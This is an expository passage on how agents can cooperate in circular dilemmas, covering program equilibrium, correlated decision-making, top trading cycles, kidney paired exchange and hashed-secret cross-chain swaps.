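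Researchers can test learning agents in circular dilemmas by configuring the coin game for any pattern of help between four agents. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) offers 20 environments for agents that both cooperate and compete, together with 16 learning algorithms. A matrix of how much each agent depends on each of the others determines the payoffs, and such a matrix could represent a one-way ring. The environments for indirect relationships, such as IndirectReciprocity, work through reputation. Reputation helps agents decide whom to trust, but a ring also restricts whom they can repay.

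## Conditional commitments and agents that can predict one another

Tit-for-tat, reputations and the algorithms that search for cycles all need later rounds in which agents can reward help or withhold their own. In a single round, A has to decide before it sees what C does. A cycle can still form if something else ties A's decision to C's, such as a binding promise, a program that reads or runs C's program, or the fact that A and C reason alike.

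### Promises that wait for one another

Suppose each agent makes a binding promise to help its successor if its predecessor helps it. With three agents, A promises "I help B if C helps me", and B and C make the corresponding promises. The agents keep their promises if all three help, but also if nobody helps, because then nobody's condition holds. No mixed outcome is possible, since help from A obliges B to help, which obliges C, which obliges A.

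The promises alone therefore don't determine what happens. One procedure starts by assuming that nobody helps, then adds each agent whose condition holds. No agent's condition holds, so nobody helps. Another procedure starts by assuming that everyone who has promised will help, then removes each agent whose condition fails. In a complete ring it removes nobody, and the cycle goes ahead. If C has made no promise, it removes A and then B, and nobody loses anything. A conditional promise is safe under this procedure because A ends up with either 2 or 0, never −1.

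A could also break the deadlock by promising to help whatever happens. B's condition would then hold, C's would follow, and A would net 2. But if C has made no promise, A loses 1, so A would want to see the other two promises first.

Contracts avoid the problem by making each promise depend on who else has signed, not on who else will act. According to *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, each party to a legal contract commits to honour it on condition that the other does too. A, B and C could all sign "I help if all three of us sign this". Who has signed is settled before anyone acts, so only one outcome remains. This requires a court to enforce the contract or a third party to hold the help in escrow, and the agents must recognise each other's commitments. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure*, object that a commitment naming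 particular counterparts rules out cooperation with other counterparts that would have led to the same decisions.

### Programs that read one another

Computer programs can make such commitments without a court if each can read the others' code before it acts. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes games in which players submit programs that choose for them. Its program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it, and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, both cooperate. If one player submits a different program, the other's program defects, so neither can gain by switching alone. Tennenholtz calls such a set of programs a program equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs.

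He also proved a version for any number of players. Each program checks all the others, and if one player's program differs, the rest hold that player to the lowest payoff they can force on it. Any outcome that gives every player at least this payoff can then be an equilibrium. In the ring, only C can affect what A gets, and the lowest payoff C can force on A is 0. C's program therefore has to refuse to help A if A's code differs, but B's program can go on helping C.

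This avoids the weakness of downstream tit-for-tat, where B refused to help C because C had refused to help A. B can now read C's code and see why C refused. The punishment is also credible in a way it was not before, because C cannot change its program after learning that A has defected.

However, comparing text is fragile. In an interview with Daniel Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld points out that an extra space breaks the match, as does writing "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" instead of "if they are the same, cooperate, otherwise defect". A ring of ten would need ten owners to submit exactly the same text.

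Other programs look at what the code does. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz and colleagues (2014) studied programs that try to prove statements about each other's behaviour. The simplest one cooperates if it finds a proof that the other player will cooperate, and otherwise defects. Two such programs cooperate with each other instead of waiting for each other forever, as the conditional promises did. This follows from Löb's theorem, which states that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S.

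The argument extends to a ring of three programs in which each helps if it can prove that its predecessor helps. Let S be the statement that all three help. If S were provable, each program would find a proof that its predecessor helps, so all three would help and S would be true. This implication is itself provable from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem S is provable, and all three help. If A submits a program that always refuses, B finds no proof that A helps and refuses C, and C then refuses A.

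The result depends on which outcome the programs try to prove. If each program refuses when it can prove that its predecessor refuses, and otherwise helps, then by the same theorem they all refuse. Oesterheld points out, for two players, that "cooperate" and "defect" are only labels in the logic, so the programs must try to prove the good outcome first. The two procedures for working out conditional promises differ in this same choice.

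An unlimited search for proofs would take forever, but Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that two such programs also cooperate if they consider only proofs up to a sufficient length. A harder problem is that it may not be feasible to prove anything useful about a large neural network, even with all of its code.

### Running the predecessor's program

It is easier to run a program than to prove something about it. But if A's program runs C's and copies the result, C's does the same with B's, and B's with A's, the process never ends. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this problem for two players with a program that cooperates outright with some small probability ε and otherwise simulates the other player's program and copies what it does. Two such programs simulate each other until one cooperates outright, and each simulation then copies that answer. Oesterheld compares this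 to tit-for-tat, with outright cooperation taking the place of the first round.

In a ring, each program can simulate its predecessor. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) mentions such circular schemes for a three-player prisoner's dilemma in which each act of cooperation benefits everyone. Neither paper gives the threshold for a circular dilemma, but we can derive it as follows.

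If all N agents use the program, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that helps outright, so everyone helps and nets b − c. Now suppose agent 1 always refuses. Agent N, its predecessor, simulates agent N − 1, which simulates agent N − 2, and so on back to agent 2, which simulates agent 1. Agent N refuses only if every one of these N − 1 programs runs its simulation instead of helping outright. The probability of that is (1 − ε)^(N−1), so agent 1 can expect

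b[1 − (1 − ε)^(N−1)].

Helping is at least as good as refusing if b − c is no smaller than this, which simplifies to

(1 − ε)^(N−1) ≥ c/b.

An agent that refuses only some of the time faces the same condition, because its saving and its expected loss shrink in proportion. With a benefit three times the cost, the limits are:

| Agents in the ring | ε can be at most | Average simulations at that ε |
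|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 0.011 | 90 |

The condition has the same form as Boyd and Richerson's threshold for upstream reciprocity, δ^(N−1) > c/b, with 1 − ε in place of δ. The simulations amount to an imagined repeated game in which each round is followed by another with probability 1 − ε. Circumstances determine δ, but the agents' designers choose ε, so they can meet the condition in a longer ring by lowering ε. This requires more computing but no unusual patience. The average number of simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, which grows roughly in proportion to the length of the ring when ε is the highest value that meets the condition.

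The conditions for unequal rings translate in the same way. In the ring with benefit-cost ratios of 3, 0.8 and 2 and efforts of 1, 2 and 1.2, C's condition under upstream tit-for-tat becomes ε ≤ 0.13.

Long rings are again more sensitive to mistakes. Suppose a program has a 2% chance of failing each time it should help, whether in a simulation or in the actual game. The highest ε that still deters defection falls slightly, to 0.41 for three agents and just under 0.10 for ten. At these levels, agents in a ring of three help 95% of the time and agents in a ring of ten help 83% of the time, because answers in the longer ring pass through more simulations, each of which can introduce a mistake.

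The programs could instead simulate their successors. C would then run A's program directly and refuse a defector with probability 1 − ε, so the condition becomes 1 − ε ≥ c/b for a ring of any length. But B, whom A failed to help, reacts late. With ten agents and an ε of 0.1, a permanent defector gets help 61% of the time if the programs simulate their predecessors, but only 10% if they simulate their successors. The defector's successor, who gets nothing, still helps 10% of the time when programs simulate predecessors and 61% when they simulate successors. A smaller ε reduces both the defector's gain and its successor's loss, but requires more computing.

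A program that simulates other programs responds the same way to any two that behave alike, even if they are written differently. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Oesterheld (2022) showed that, in the two-player case, his program also forms a cooperative equilibrium with a program that relies on proofs.

### Simulating everyone at once

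A program that simulates only its successor cannot tell a justified refusal from defection, so it can punish the innocent, as downstream tit-for-tat does. To apply a rule based on standing, B would also have to know how A behaved.

Simulating several programs brings back the problem of endless simulation. If each of three programs simulates the other two with probability 1 − ε, each simulation starts nearly two more on average. Cooper and colleagues show that when ε is below one half, the probability that the process ends is at most ε/(1 − ε), or about 11% for an ε of 0.1.

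They solve this by making the simulations stop together. Each program receives a long list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and finds the first one below ε. If that is the first number on the list, the program acts as if it were in the first round of a repeated game; if it is the fifth, the program acts as if four rounds had already been played. It reconstructs those rounds by running all the programs, including itself, on the same list with one or more numbers removed from the front, which puts them in earlier rounds. It then applies its strategy to that history. The number of simulations would still explode if the program repeated identical ones, but storing results can keep the expected running time finite.

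The payoffs these programs can sustain depend on whether they all receive the same list. If they do, every program reconstructs the same history, and the single real round corresponds exactly to a repeated game that ends after each round with probability ε. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for this case, showing that if ε is small enough, the programs can sustain the same range of payoffs as patient agents in a repeated game.

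If each program has its own private list of random numbers, the result is weaker in general. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. Each gets 10 if all three cooperate, and a lone defector gets 14. The other two can punish a defector only if both hire a lawyer, in which case everyone gets 9. With private lists, each of the two detects a defection independently, through its own simulations. A pirate who defects three quarters of the time can expect at least 10.66 pieces, because too often only one of the others hires a lawyer. Cooper and colleagues prove that no programs relying purely on simulation can sustain full cooperation in this game without shared randomness.

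This difficulty does not arise in a simple ring, because only C can punish A, so C does not have to coordinate with anyone. Cooper and colleagues also prove the full result with private lists for games in which each player's payoff is the sum of separate effects of each player's action. The ring is such a game, since A's payoff is what it gains from C's help minus what it gives up by helping. If A refuses with probability q, it gains qc, but C detects the refusal with a probability of at least q(1 − ε), so A loses at least q(1 − ε)b. The condition is again 1 − ε ≥ c/b, whatever the length of the ring, and the programs can now avoid punishing agents who refused for good reason.

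Shared randomness therefore adds little in a simple ring. It doesn't widen the range of possible average payoffs, because these depend only on how often each agent helps, not on whether the agents help at the same time. Shared randomness would matter in a network where several agents must act together to punish another.

These theorems do not determine how the gains are divided. In the ring, any division that leaves each member with more than 0, even a very wasteful one, is an equilibrium for some set of programs. Oesterheld has mixed feelings about such results because they also allow outcomes barely better for a player than the worst punishment. The members still have to agree on how much effort each will make before they write their programs.

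The agents must also be able to see each other's programs and be sure that the code they see is the code that will run. Oesterheld expects that agents will usually see less than the full source code, partly because their owners have secrets to protect. He suggests experiments with language models, where one player might know another's prompt but be unable to do much with the model's parameters.

### Agents that reason alike

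Some theorists argue that agents who cannot read, run or observe one another can still cooperate in a single round if they think in similar ways. Douglas Hofstadter tested this idea in 1983 with a letter to twenty friends, which he reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (1985). Each friend had to choose, without consulting anyone, whether to cooperate or defect in a prisoner's dilemma with all nineteen others. Each would get 57 dollars if all cooperated and 19 if all defected.

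Hofstadter argued that if reason alone determines the answer, all the players must reach the same one, just as two schoolchildren who divide 507 by 13 both get 39. The only possible outcomes are then that everyone cooperates or everyone defects, and universal cooperation pays more. He called this reasoning superrationality. Of the first seven friends whose answers he describes, five defected, including Robert Axelrod, whose simulations had helped make tit-for-tat famous.

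*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) applies the idea to a ring. In its "donation circle", six participants each choose between giving their successor 5 dollars and keeping 2 dollars for themselves. They decide once, without communicating, and know that they all make decisions in similar ways. A participant should give if its own choice is good evidence of what its predecessor will choose.

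How good the evidence has to be follows from a short calculation. Let p be the probability that C helps, in A's estimation, if A helps, and let q be the same probability if A defects. A expects pb − c from helping and qb from defecting, so helping is better if

p − q > c/b.

In the running example, p − q has to exceed one third, which it does if A expects C to match A's choice more than two times in three. In the donation circle it has to exceed 0.4. This difference replaces the δ^(N−1) of upstream reciprocity, but it does not contain N. Oesterheld concludes that the length of the ring does not matter, because each agent needs to resemble only its own predecessor. In the repeated version of his game, by contrast, a single participant who fails to pass on a reaction breaks the causal path between the others.

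The conclusion holds only if the agents in a longer ring are no more varied. If one member is known to defect whatever happens, its successor has no reason to help. If the next agent can work this out, it has no reason to help either, and so on round the ring. Oesterheld describes this unravelling in an open chain, where the first agent has no predecessor. Agents who don't know their position in a long chain can still cooperate, since each probably has a predecessor who reasons as it does. If they know their positions, the first agent defects and the rest may follow. A ring has no first agent, so the unravelling can start only if some member is known to be an exception.

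Unequal positions also weaken the argument. The difference each member needs equals its threshold for δ under public monitoring. In the ring with ratios of 3, 0.8 and 2, if the efforts are 1, 2 and 1.2, C therefore needs a much larger difference than A. If A helps for reasons that hardly apply to C, A's choice is poor evidence of C's. Setting efforts so that everyone earns the same return lowers the highest requirement and makes the members' reasons more alike.

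More information can make cooperation harder here, whereas under public monitoring it made cooperation easier. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who reliably tells each participant what the others are going to choose. Once A knows what C will do, A's own choice is no longer evidence about C's, so p equals q and A does better to defect, even if C will help. Agents could protect themselves by committing to help before they learn what the others will choose. Some decision theories build this in by recommending whatever an agent would have committed to before it learned anything.

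### Does evidence about others count as a reason?

Sidney Nagel, one of the friends who defected, gave Hofstadter the main objection: "what I do isn't going to affect what anybody else does." Causal decision theory applies the same reasoning to all choices, since it holds that agents should consider only what their actions bring about. A's help does not cause C to help. Whatever C does, A is 1 better off defecting, even if A learns that C probably resembles A.

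Critics support the objection with cases in which acting for the sake of good news looks foolish. In one, people who chew gum die of throat abscesses far more often than others, but only because a gene causes both the abscesses and a liking for gum. Chewing protects people with or without the gene. Someone who avoids gum because chewing would be a bad sign gives up that protection and gains nothing. According to the objection, A makes the same mistake by helping B in order to have evidence that C helps.

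Oesterheld replies that the two correlations differ in kind, because the gene influences the choice from outside, while A and C agree because they work through the same problem by the same method. Someone who reads the study and reasons from it to a decision also learns little about their genes from that decision, since the reasoning already explains it. The causal argument looks weakest in a case he adds, where C is an exact copy of A in exactly the same situation and both are deterministic. A and C must then make the same choice, so the argument that A does better by defecting "whatever C does" relies on two impossible outcomes.

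Philosophers have not settled the question. Much of the debate concerns Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a large prize in a closed box only if it expected the player to leave a second, smaller prize untouched. In a survey that Oesterheld cites, about 30% of professional philosophers favoured taking both prizes, as causal decision theory recommends, and about 20% favoured leaving the smaller one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favour taking both.

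For some rings the dispute makes no practical difference. If one designer writes a single program that will run in all three positions, and wants each copy to do well, the designer's choice causes all three decisions. Each copy gets 2 if they all help and 0 if they all refuse, so causal decision theory also recommends a program that helps. An agent that expects to be copied later can reason the same way and commit to helping beforehand. The theories disagree when the three agents already exist and each has to decide for itself.

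In those cases, the larger obstacle may be that the correlation is too weak. Oesterheld thinks that people on Earth seldom resemble each other closely enough in the relevant way, and usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide. He mainly applies the idea to civilisations too far apart ever to interact, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* now lists this application as "evidential cooperation in large worlds". Very weak correlations could be enough there, because one decision would be evidence about an enormous number of others. In a ring, each member receives help from only one predecessor, so the correlation with that predecessor has to exceed c/b by itself.

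## Exchanging everything at once

Later rounds, enforceable promises, readable programs and similar ways of reasoning can assure A that C will help. A doesn't need this assurance if no one can help unless everyone does. In the running example, A then can't get 3 by taking C's help without giving its own. If B and C both agree to the exchange, A gets 2 by agreeing and 0 by refusing. If either refuses, A gets 0 whatever it does.

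Deciding at the same moment isn't enough to make the agents cooperate, because they also do this in the ordinary one-round game and still defect. Someone first has to find the cycle, and then something has to make their acts depend on one another.

### Top trading cycles

Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf published a method for finding cycles in 1974 and credited it to David Gale. It is called the top trading cycles algorithm. Each trader owns one indivisible item, such as a house, and wants only one. Nobody uses money. The algorithm repeats three steps:

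1. Each trader points to the owner of the item it likes best among those still available. It may point to itself.
2. Since every trader points to somebody and there are finitely many traders, the arrows must form at least one cycle. Everyone in a cycle takes the item they are pointing to and leaves the market.
3. The remaining traders point again, until nobody is left.

Suppose five traders have these preferences:

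| Trader | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C's house | own house | – |
| B | A's house | own house | – |
| C | B's house | own house | – |
| D | A's house | E's house | own house |
| E | B's house | D's house | own house |

In the first round, A points to C, C to B, and B to A. They form a cycle, so A's house goes to B, B's to C, and C's to A. No two of them could have made a deal, since none of them wants the house of the trader who wants theirs. D and E also point to A and B in this round, but nobody points to them. In the second round, they point to each other and swap.

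This outcome is in the core, which means no group could do better by trading only among its own members. A, B and C already have their first choices. D and E could improve only by getting a house from A or B, who would gain nothing by trading with them. The same argument applies round by round in a market of any size, provided no trader is indifferent between two items.

Alvin Roth proved in 1982 that no trader can gain by misreporting its preferences. Suppose D would leave in the second round if it told the truth. The traders who leave in the first round do so in cycles that don't include D. Their arrows lead only to each other, so D cannot break up these cycles or join them by changing its report. D therefore cannot get any of the houses traded in the first round, and by telling the truth it gets its favourite among the rest.

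A clearinghouse that made as many trades as possible would lack both properties. Suppose P and Q like each other's houses best. P would also accept R's house, and Q would accept S's. R wants only P's house, and S wants only Q's. The algorithm lets P and Q swap, which leaves R and S with their own houses. To maximise the number of trades, the clearinghouse would pair P with R and Q with S. But P and Q would do better by ignoring it and swapping with each other, or by both claiming that they would accept only each other's houses.

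### Kidneys from incompatible donors

Kidney exchange programmes nevertheless try to maximise the number of transplants. Roth, Sönmez and Ünver explain in *Efficient Kidney Exchange* (2007) that most of the doctors they worked with considered all compatible kidneys from living donors about equally good. Two patients in P and Q's position would then have no reason to insist on each other's donors.

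Each patient in these programmes has a friend or relative who is willing to donate a kidney, but the patient cannot accept it. Their blood types may be incompatible. Type O patients can receive only O kidneys, type A patients A or O, type B patients B or O, and type AB patients any type. The patient may also have antibodies against the donor's tissue. United States law has banned the sale of kidneys since 1984, so an incompatible pair cannot sell one kidney and buy another, and has to find other pairs to trade with.

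Roth and colleagues give an example that forms a true circular dilemma. The pairs are:

- pair 1, with a type A patient and a B donor
- pair 2, with a B patient and an A donor
- pair 3, with an A patient and an A donor whose kidney that patient's antibodies would attack.

Pairs 1 and 2 would normally swap, but patient 1 also has antibodies against donor 2. Donor 1 can give to patient 2, donor 2 to patient 3, and donor 3 to patient 1. No two pairs can exchange on their own.

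Surgeons traditionally perform all the operations in such a cycle simultaneously, because otherwise a donor could back out after their own patient had received a kidney. The pair due to receive that donor's kidney might already have given its own, and would then have no kidney and nothing left to trade. A two-way exchange therefore requires four simultaneous operations, and a three-way exchange requires six. If the three pairs are at different hospitals, each hospital performs only two.

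### How much three-way exchange adds

In another example from Roth and colleagues, nine pairs can get at most six transplants through two-way exchanges, but eight if three-way exchanges are also possible. One of the two extra transplants arises because three of the pairs have a patient and a donor who both have blood type A, and two-way exchanges always leave one of these pairs out.

The other comes from better use of a scarce O kidney. A pair with a B patient and an O donor could swap directly with a pair that has an A patient and a B donor. But if the O kidney goes instead to an O patient whose donor is type A, that donor can give to the A patient, and the B donor can give to the B patient. Three patients then benefit instead of two. Many three-way exchanges therefore do more than resolve circular dilemmas.

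Roth and colleagues also simulated pools of incompatible pairs, using data on American patients. They generated 500 pools of each size and found the largest possible number of transplants in each. The table shows the averages.

| Pairs in the pool | Two-way only | Up to three-way | Up to four-way | Any length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8.9 | 11.3 | 11.8 | 12.0 |
| 50 | 21.8 | 27.3 | 28.0 | 28.1 |
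| 100 | 49.7 | 59.7 | 60.4 | 60.4 |

Three-way exchange increases the number of transplants by 27% in the smallest pools and 20% in the largest. Longer cycles add little. There are only four blood types, so at least two patients in any cycle of five must have the same one. If compatibility depends only on blood type, those two patients can trade the kidneys they were going to receive, which usually splits the cycle into two shorter ones. If one of them was going to receive a kidney from the other's donor, the trade leaves a pair with only its own donor, and the proof needs further assumptions about the pool to place that pair elsewhere. In practice, antibodies can also rule out a transplant, but cycles of up to four were still enough to reach the maximum in 485 of the 500 largest pools.

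Waiting for pairs to accumulate also allows more transplants. In simulations with pools of 100 pairs, two-way and three-way exchanges produced 52.4 transplants when pairs were matched as soon as an exchange became possible, compared with 59.7 when the whole pool was matched together.

About 40% of pairs remain unmatched even in the largest pools. Most of these pairs have an O patient and an A or B donor. Roth and colleagues pointed out that compatible pairs could help by joining. For example, an A patient with an O donor doesn't need an exchange but might get a kidney from a younger donor through one, leaving the O kidney for someone else. The National Kidney Registry (2024), a large American exchange programme, reported that compatible pairs were bringing in more O donors, and that the median wait for type O patients had fallen from 3.4 to 2.5 months.

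### Why the best set of cycles is hard to find

In a large pool, many cycles overlap, and each pair can take part in only one. Suppose that among six pairs, the possible cycles are 1-2-3, 4-5-6 and 2-3-4. A programme that starts with 2-3-4 produces three transplants and blocks the other two cycles, which together would have produced six.

If only two-way exchanges are allowed, a computer can find the best set quickly. It links every two pairs that can swap, then finds the largest set of links in which no pair appears twice. Jack Edmonds published an efficient method for this in 1965.

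The problem is also easy if cycles can be of any length. The computer can then assign a different donor to each patient, and a pair doesn't trade if the patient is assigned their own donor. Any such assignment is made up of cycles, so the computer only has to find the one with the most transplants, and there are fast methods for this. This depends on each pair trading one kidney for one. Farina, Dickerson and Sandholm (2017), in *Operation Frames and Clubs in Kidney Exchange*, prove that when groups of patients and donors trade as "clubs", the problem becomes hard even without a length limit.

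A limit of three is harder because it applies to whole cycles, so the computer can no longer judge each link from a donor to a patient separately. A link that looks useful may belong only to a cycle of seven. David Abraham, Avrim Blum and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2007 that the problem is NP-hard for three or any higher fixed limit, which means that no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. According to *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), finding a set guaranteed to be close to the best is also hard.

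Programmes cope by using integer programming. The computer gives each possible cycle a variable that is 1 if the programme uses the cycle and 0 if it doesn't. It then maximises the number of transplants while allowing each pair in at most one chosen cycle. A pool of 100 pairs can contain up to 4,950 two-way and 323,400 three-way cycles, and a pool of 1,000 pairs can contain more than 332 million three-way cycles. Abraham and colleagues therefore wrote a solver that adds cycles to the calculation only as needed.

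NP-hardness describes the worst case, and real pools have more structure. *Small Representations of Big Kidney Exchange Graphs* (2016) shows that the problem can be solved efficiently in a model that sorts patients and donors into types. But even a perfect solver may find several sets of exchanges with the same number of transplants, and somebody then has to decide which patients get priority.

### Chains that start with a gift

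A donor who wants nothing in return can remove the need for simultaneous operations. This donor gives a kidney to the patient in one pair, that pair's donor gives to the patient in the next, and so on. Every pair receives a kidney before it gives one. If a donor backs out, the next patient doesn't get the promised kidney but still has a donor to offer in another exchange. In the running example, this order would leave B with 0 instead of −1 after A defects. An open chain normally fails because nobody repays the first helper, but this donor doesn't ask for repayment.

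Rees, Kopke and colleagues (2009), in *A Nonsimultaneous, Extended, Altruistic-Donor Chain*, reported a chain of ten transplants that began with an altruistic donor in July 2007. Half of the transplants relied on "bridge donors", who gave a kidney up to five months after their own patients had received one.

Chains also lose less when a planned transplant proves impossible. Suppose each transplant has an 80% chance of being possible, independently of the others, and the doctors find out before anyone operates. A cycle of ten goes ahead only if all ten transplants are possible. This happens 11% of the time, so the cycle averages 1.1 transplants. A chain of ten can continue up to the first failure and averages 3.6. A cycle of three averages 1.5, so under these assumptions it does better than a cycle of ten, even ignoring the difficulty of arranging twenty operations at once.

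Bridge donors have already got what they wanted, so a purely self-interested donor would back out. An early simulation assumed that 5% of bridge donors would do so each month, and 35% of its chains broke as a result.

Cowan, Gritsch and colleagues (2017), in *Broken Chains and Reneging*, found a much lower rate when they reviewed all 1,748 transplants that the National Kidney Registry arranged between 2008 and May 2016. Of 344 chains, 20 broke, or 5.8%. Only six broke because a donor chose not to continue, and those six donors were 1.5% of the 407 bridge donors. Eight broke because a donor developed a medical problem while waiting, such as an injury or newly diagnosed cancer. Four broke because the recipient's surgeon declined the kidney. Broken chains were about as long as the others, averaging 4.8 transplants compared with 4.6.

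No donors changed their minds after 2012, although the registry used 139 bridge donors from 2013 to 2015. The registry had also become more cautious, and the number of bridge donors per chain fell from 3.2 in 2009 to 0.7 in 2015. Every patient who lost a promised kidney eventually received another, usually within six months of returning to the programme, because the registry ended later chains with these patients.

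These figures suggest that few donors would back out if operations weren't simultaneous, and Cowan and colleagues conclude that programmes can stop requiring simultaneous operations. But the donors had passed medical and psychiatric evaluations, which probably excluded many who were unsure. Whether a donor had a good medical reason to withdraw is also a matter of judgement, and one author worked for the registry. The registry normally carried out each cycle in a single day, so the data don't show how often donors would back out of a cycle, where the consequences would be worse. Surgeons elsewhere have tried cycles with operations on different days, with a kidney from a deceased donor as insurance, and no donor backed out.

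Exchange now accounts for a large share of living donation in some countries. Lentine, Smith and colleagues, in *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report* (2026), count 6,419 transplants from living donors in the United States in 2024, of which 23.4%, or about 1,500, came through exchanges. The National Kidney Registry alone reports 1,744 transplants for the same year, but its total also includes direct donations and vouchers, which let a donor give now so that a chosen patient can receive a kidney later.

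In Britain, which has a single national programme, exchanges made up about 18% of living-donor kidney transplants in 2023, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Strategies to Advance Kidney Exchange Programs*. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual Report on Living Donor Kidney Transplantation 2024/25* states that 72% of the transplants its scheme identifies go ahead and 48% of registered patients have received one. Other countries are only starting. *Kidney Paired Donation (KPD) in Brazil*, published in 2026, describes that country's first three-way exchange.

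### Swaps that use a hashed secret

Digital assets are easier to lock up than a donor's kidney, which nobody can hold in escrow for a week while the other pairs get ready. Locking up the assets makes it possible to complete a cycle safely even though its transfers happen one after another.

*Atomic Cross-Chain Swaps* (Herlihy, 2018) gives the example of Alice, Bob and Carol. Alice has a lesser-known cryptocurrency and wants Carol's Cadillac. Carol wants bitcoins for it. Bob has bitcoins and will accept Alice's currency. Ownership of each asset, including the car, is recorded on a separate blockchain, a public record that nobody can alter afterwards. An owner can lock an asset in a "smart contract", a program on the blockchain that hands the asset over if certain conditions are met and otherwise returns it.

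The method relies on a hash function H, which turns a secret s into a code h = H(s). Anyone can check whether a given s produces h, but nobody can work out s from h in practice. Let Δ be enough time for one person to publish or trigger a contract and for another to notice. With all deadlines counted from the start, the swap has six steps:

1. Alice chooses a secret s and locks her coins in a contract that contains h. Bob can claim them by submitting s before time 6Δ. After that, they return to Alice.
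2. When Bob sees Alice's contract, he locks his bitcoins in one for Carol, with the same h and a deadline of 5Δ.
3. When Carol sees Bob's contract, she locks the title to her car in one for Alice, with the same h and a deadline of 4Δ.
4. Alice submits s to Carol's contract and gets the car. Carol can now see s.
5. Carol submits s to Bob's contract and gets the bitcoins. Bob can now see s.
6. Bob submits s to Alice's contract and gets her coins.

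The contracts go round the ring in the same direction as the payments, and the secret goes round in the opposite direction. If someone stops during the first three steps, nobody reveals the secret, and all the assets return to their owners.

If someone stops later, only that person can lose. Bob gives up his bitcoins only if Carol submits s. He can then see s and has at least Δ left to claim Alice's coins. Carol is protected in the same way, because Alice can take the car only by revealing s to her. Alice is safe because she doesn't reveal s until the car is there for her to claim. If Carol then fails to collect her bitcoins, Alice has the car, Bob gets his bitcoins back, and only Carol loses.

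Both the order and the deadlines matter. If Carol published her contract before Bob published his, Alice could take the car and Carol would get nothing for it. If Bob's and Alice's contracts had the same deadline, Carol could claim the bitcoins at the last moment and leave Bob no time to claim Alice's coins.

This procedure also avoids the deadlock that conditional promises can produce. Alice acts first, but she risks nothing because she alone knows the secret.

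Herlihy extends the method to any number of parties and more complicated patterns of transfers. Some of the parties, called leaders, create the secrets, and the others wait for incoming contracts before publishing their own. Every cycle must contain at least one leader, since otherwise its members would wait for each other forever. A single ring needs only one leader. *On HTLC-Based Protocols for Multi-Party Cross-Chain Swaps* (2024) proves that if only one party creates a secret, that party must belong to every cycle in the network.

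### Why every party must be reachable from every other

Herlihy calls a swap protocol atomic if all the transfers take place when everyone follows it, no one who follows it ends up worse off, whatever the others do, and no group can gain by departing from it together. He proves that such a protocol can exist only if the network of transfers is strongly connected, meaning that one can get from any party to any other by following the transfers.

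Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol form their ring, but Carol is also meant to give something to Dave, who gives nothing to anyone. The three can then complete the exchange without Dave, and Carol is better off if they do. The same happens whenever one part of a network gives to another part from which no transfers lead back.

This kind of cheating doesn't work if the network is strongly connected. Suppose a group withholds a transfer it owes to somebody outside the group. That person follows the protocol and never makes a transfer without receiving one, so the next person along the path doesn't receive theirs either. This continues until the path leads back to the group, so a group that transfers nothing to outsiders receives nothing from them.

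Strong connection doesn't guarantee that an exchange is worth making. Herlihy assumes that every party prefers the whole deal to no deal, so the parties have to agree on amounts beforehand. Even then, somebody could tie up the assets of parties that follow the protocol by repeatedly proposing attractive swaps and abandoning them. Herlihy suggests that parties might have to post bonds, but leaves open how this would work. Alice also has an advantage in the example, because she can wait to see whether prices change before she reveals the secret.

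Longer rings make both problems worse. With three parties, Alice's coins may stay locked for 6Δ. Each additional party adds 2Δ, because there is one more contract to publish and trigger, so the first deadline in a ring of ten would be 20Δ.

### Rings in file-sharing networks

Agents don't need escrow if they can exchange help in small enough pieces. Aperjis, Johari and Freedman (2011), in *Bilateral and Multilateral Exchanges for Peer-Assisted Content Distribution*, discuss peer-to-peer networks, where people download files from each other's computers. They explain that in BitTorrent, a user gets data from another user in return for sending data to that same user. This doesn't work in a ring, where each user sends data to one user and needs data from a different one.

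Anagnostakis and Greenwald (2004), in *Exchange-based Incentive Mechanisms for Peer-to-Peer File Sharing*, proposed that peers give priority to anyone who can provide a similar service in return at the same time. They extended the idea to rings, in which each peer uploads to the next, and described an algorithm for finding these rings. They used simulations to study how such exchanges affect performance.

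If the ring transfers files in small blocks, each peer can stop as soon as its predecessor does. This is upstream tit-for-tat with very short rounds. Suppose ten peers are exchanging files of 1,000 blocks each and one of them stops uploading. The refusal takes nine rounds to travel around the ring, so the defector gets nine blocks without uploading any in return, less than 1% of a file. Its successor loses at most one block's worth of uploading. If the ten peers exchanged whole files one after another, each would risk losing a whole file.

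Short rounds also make the required patience easy to achieve. With the usual payoffs, a ring of ten needs a δ of 0.89. That may be a lot to expect of people who meet once a year, but peers who exchange a block every second, and will probably still be connected a second later, reach it easily. The incentive to cooperate weakens only near the end of the download, when few blocks remain.

Peers still have to find a ring, and if one of them leaves, the rest have to search again. The longer the ring, the sooner someone is likely to leave. The method also gives peers no reason to upload to anyone who currently wants nothing.

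### Help whose quality shows later

Exchanging everything at once guarantees that everyone hands something over, but not that it is any good. Suppose each member of the three-person ring can help carelessly, losing 0.2 and giving the recipient 0.6, and the recipient can't tell until the exchange is over. If the others help carefully, A gets 2 by doing the same and 2.8 by being careless. Carelessness is dominant, as refusal was in the original dilemma, and if all three are careless, each nets 0.4 instead of 2.

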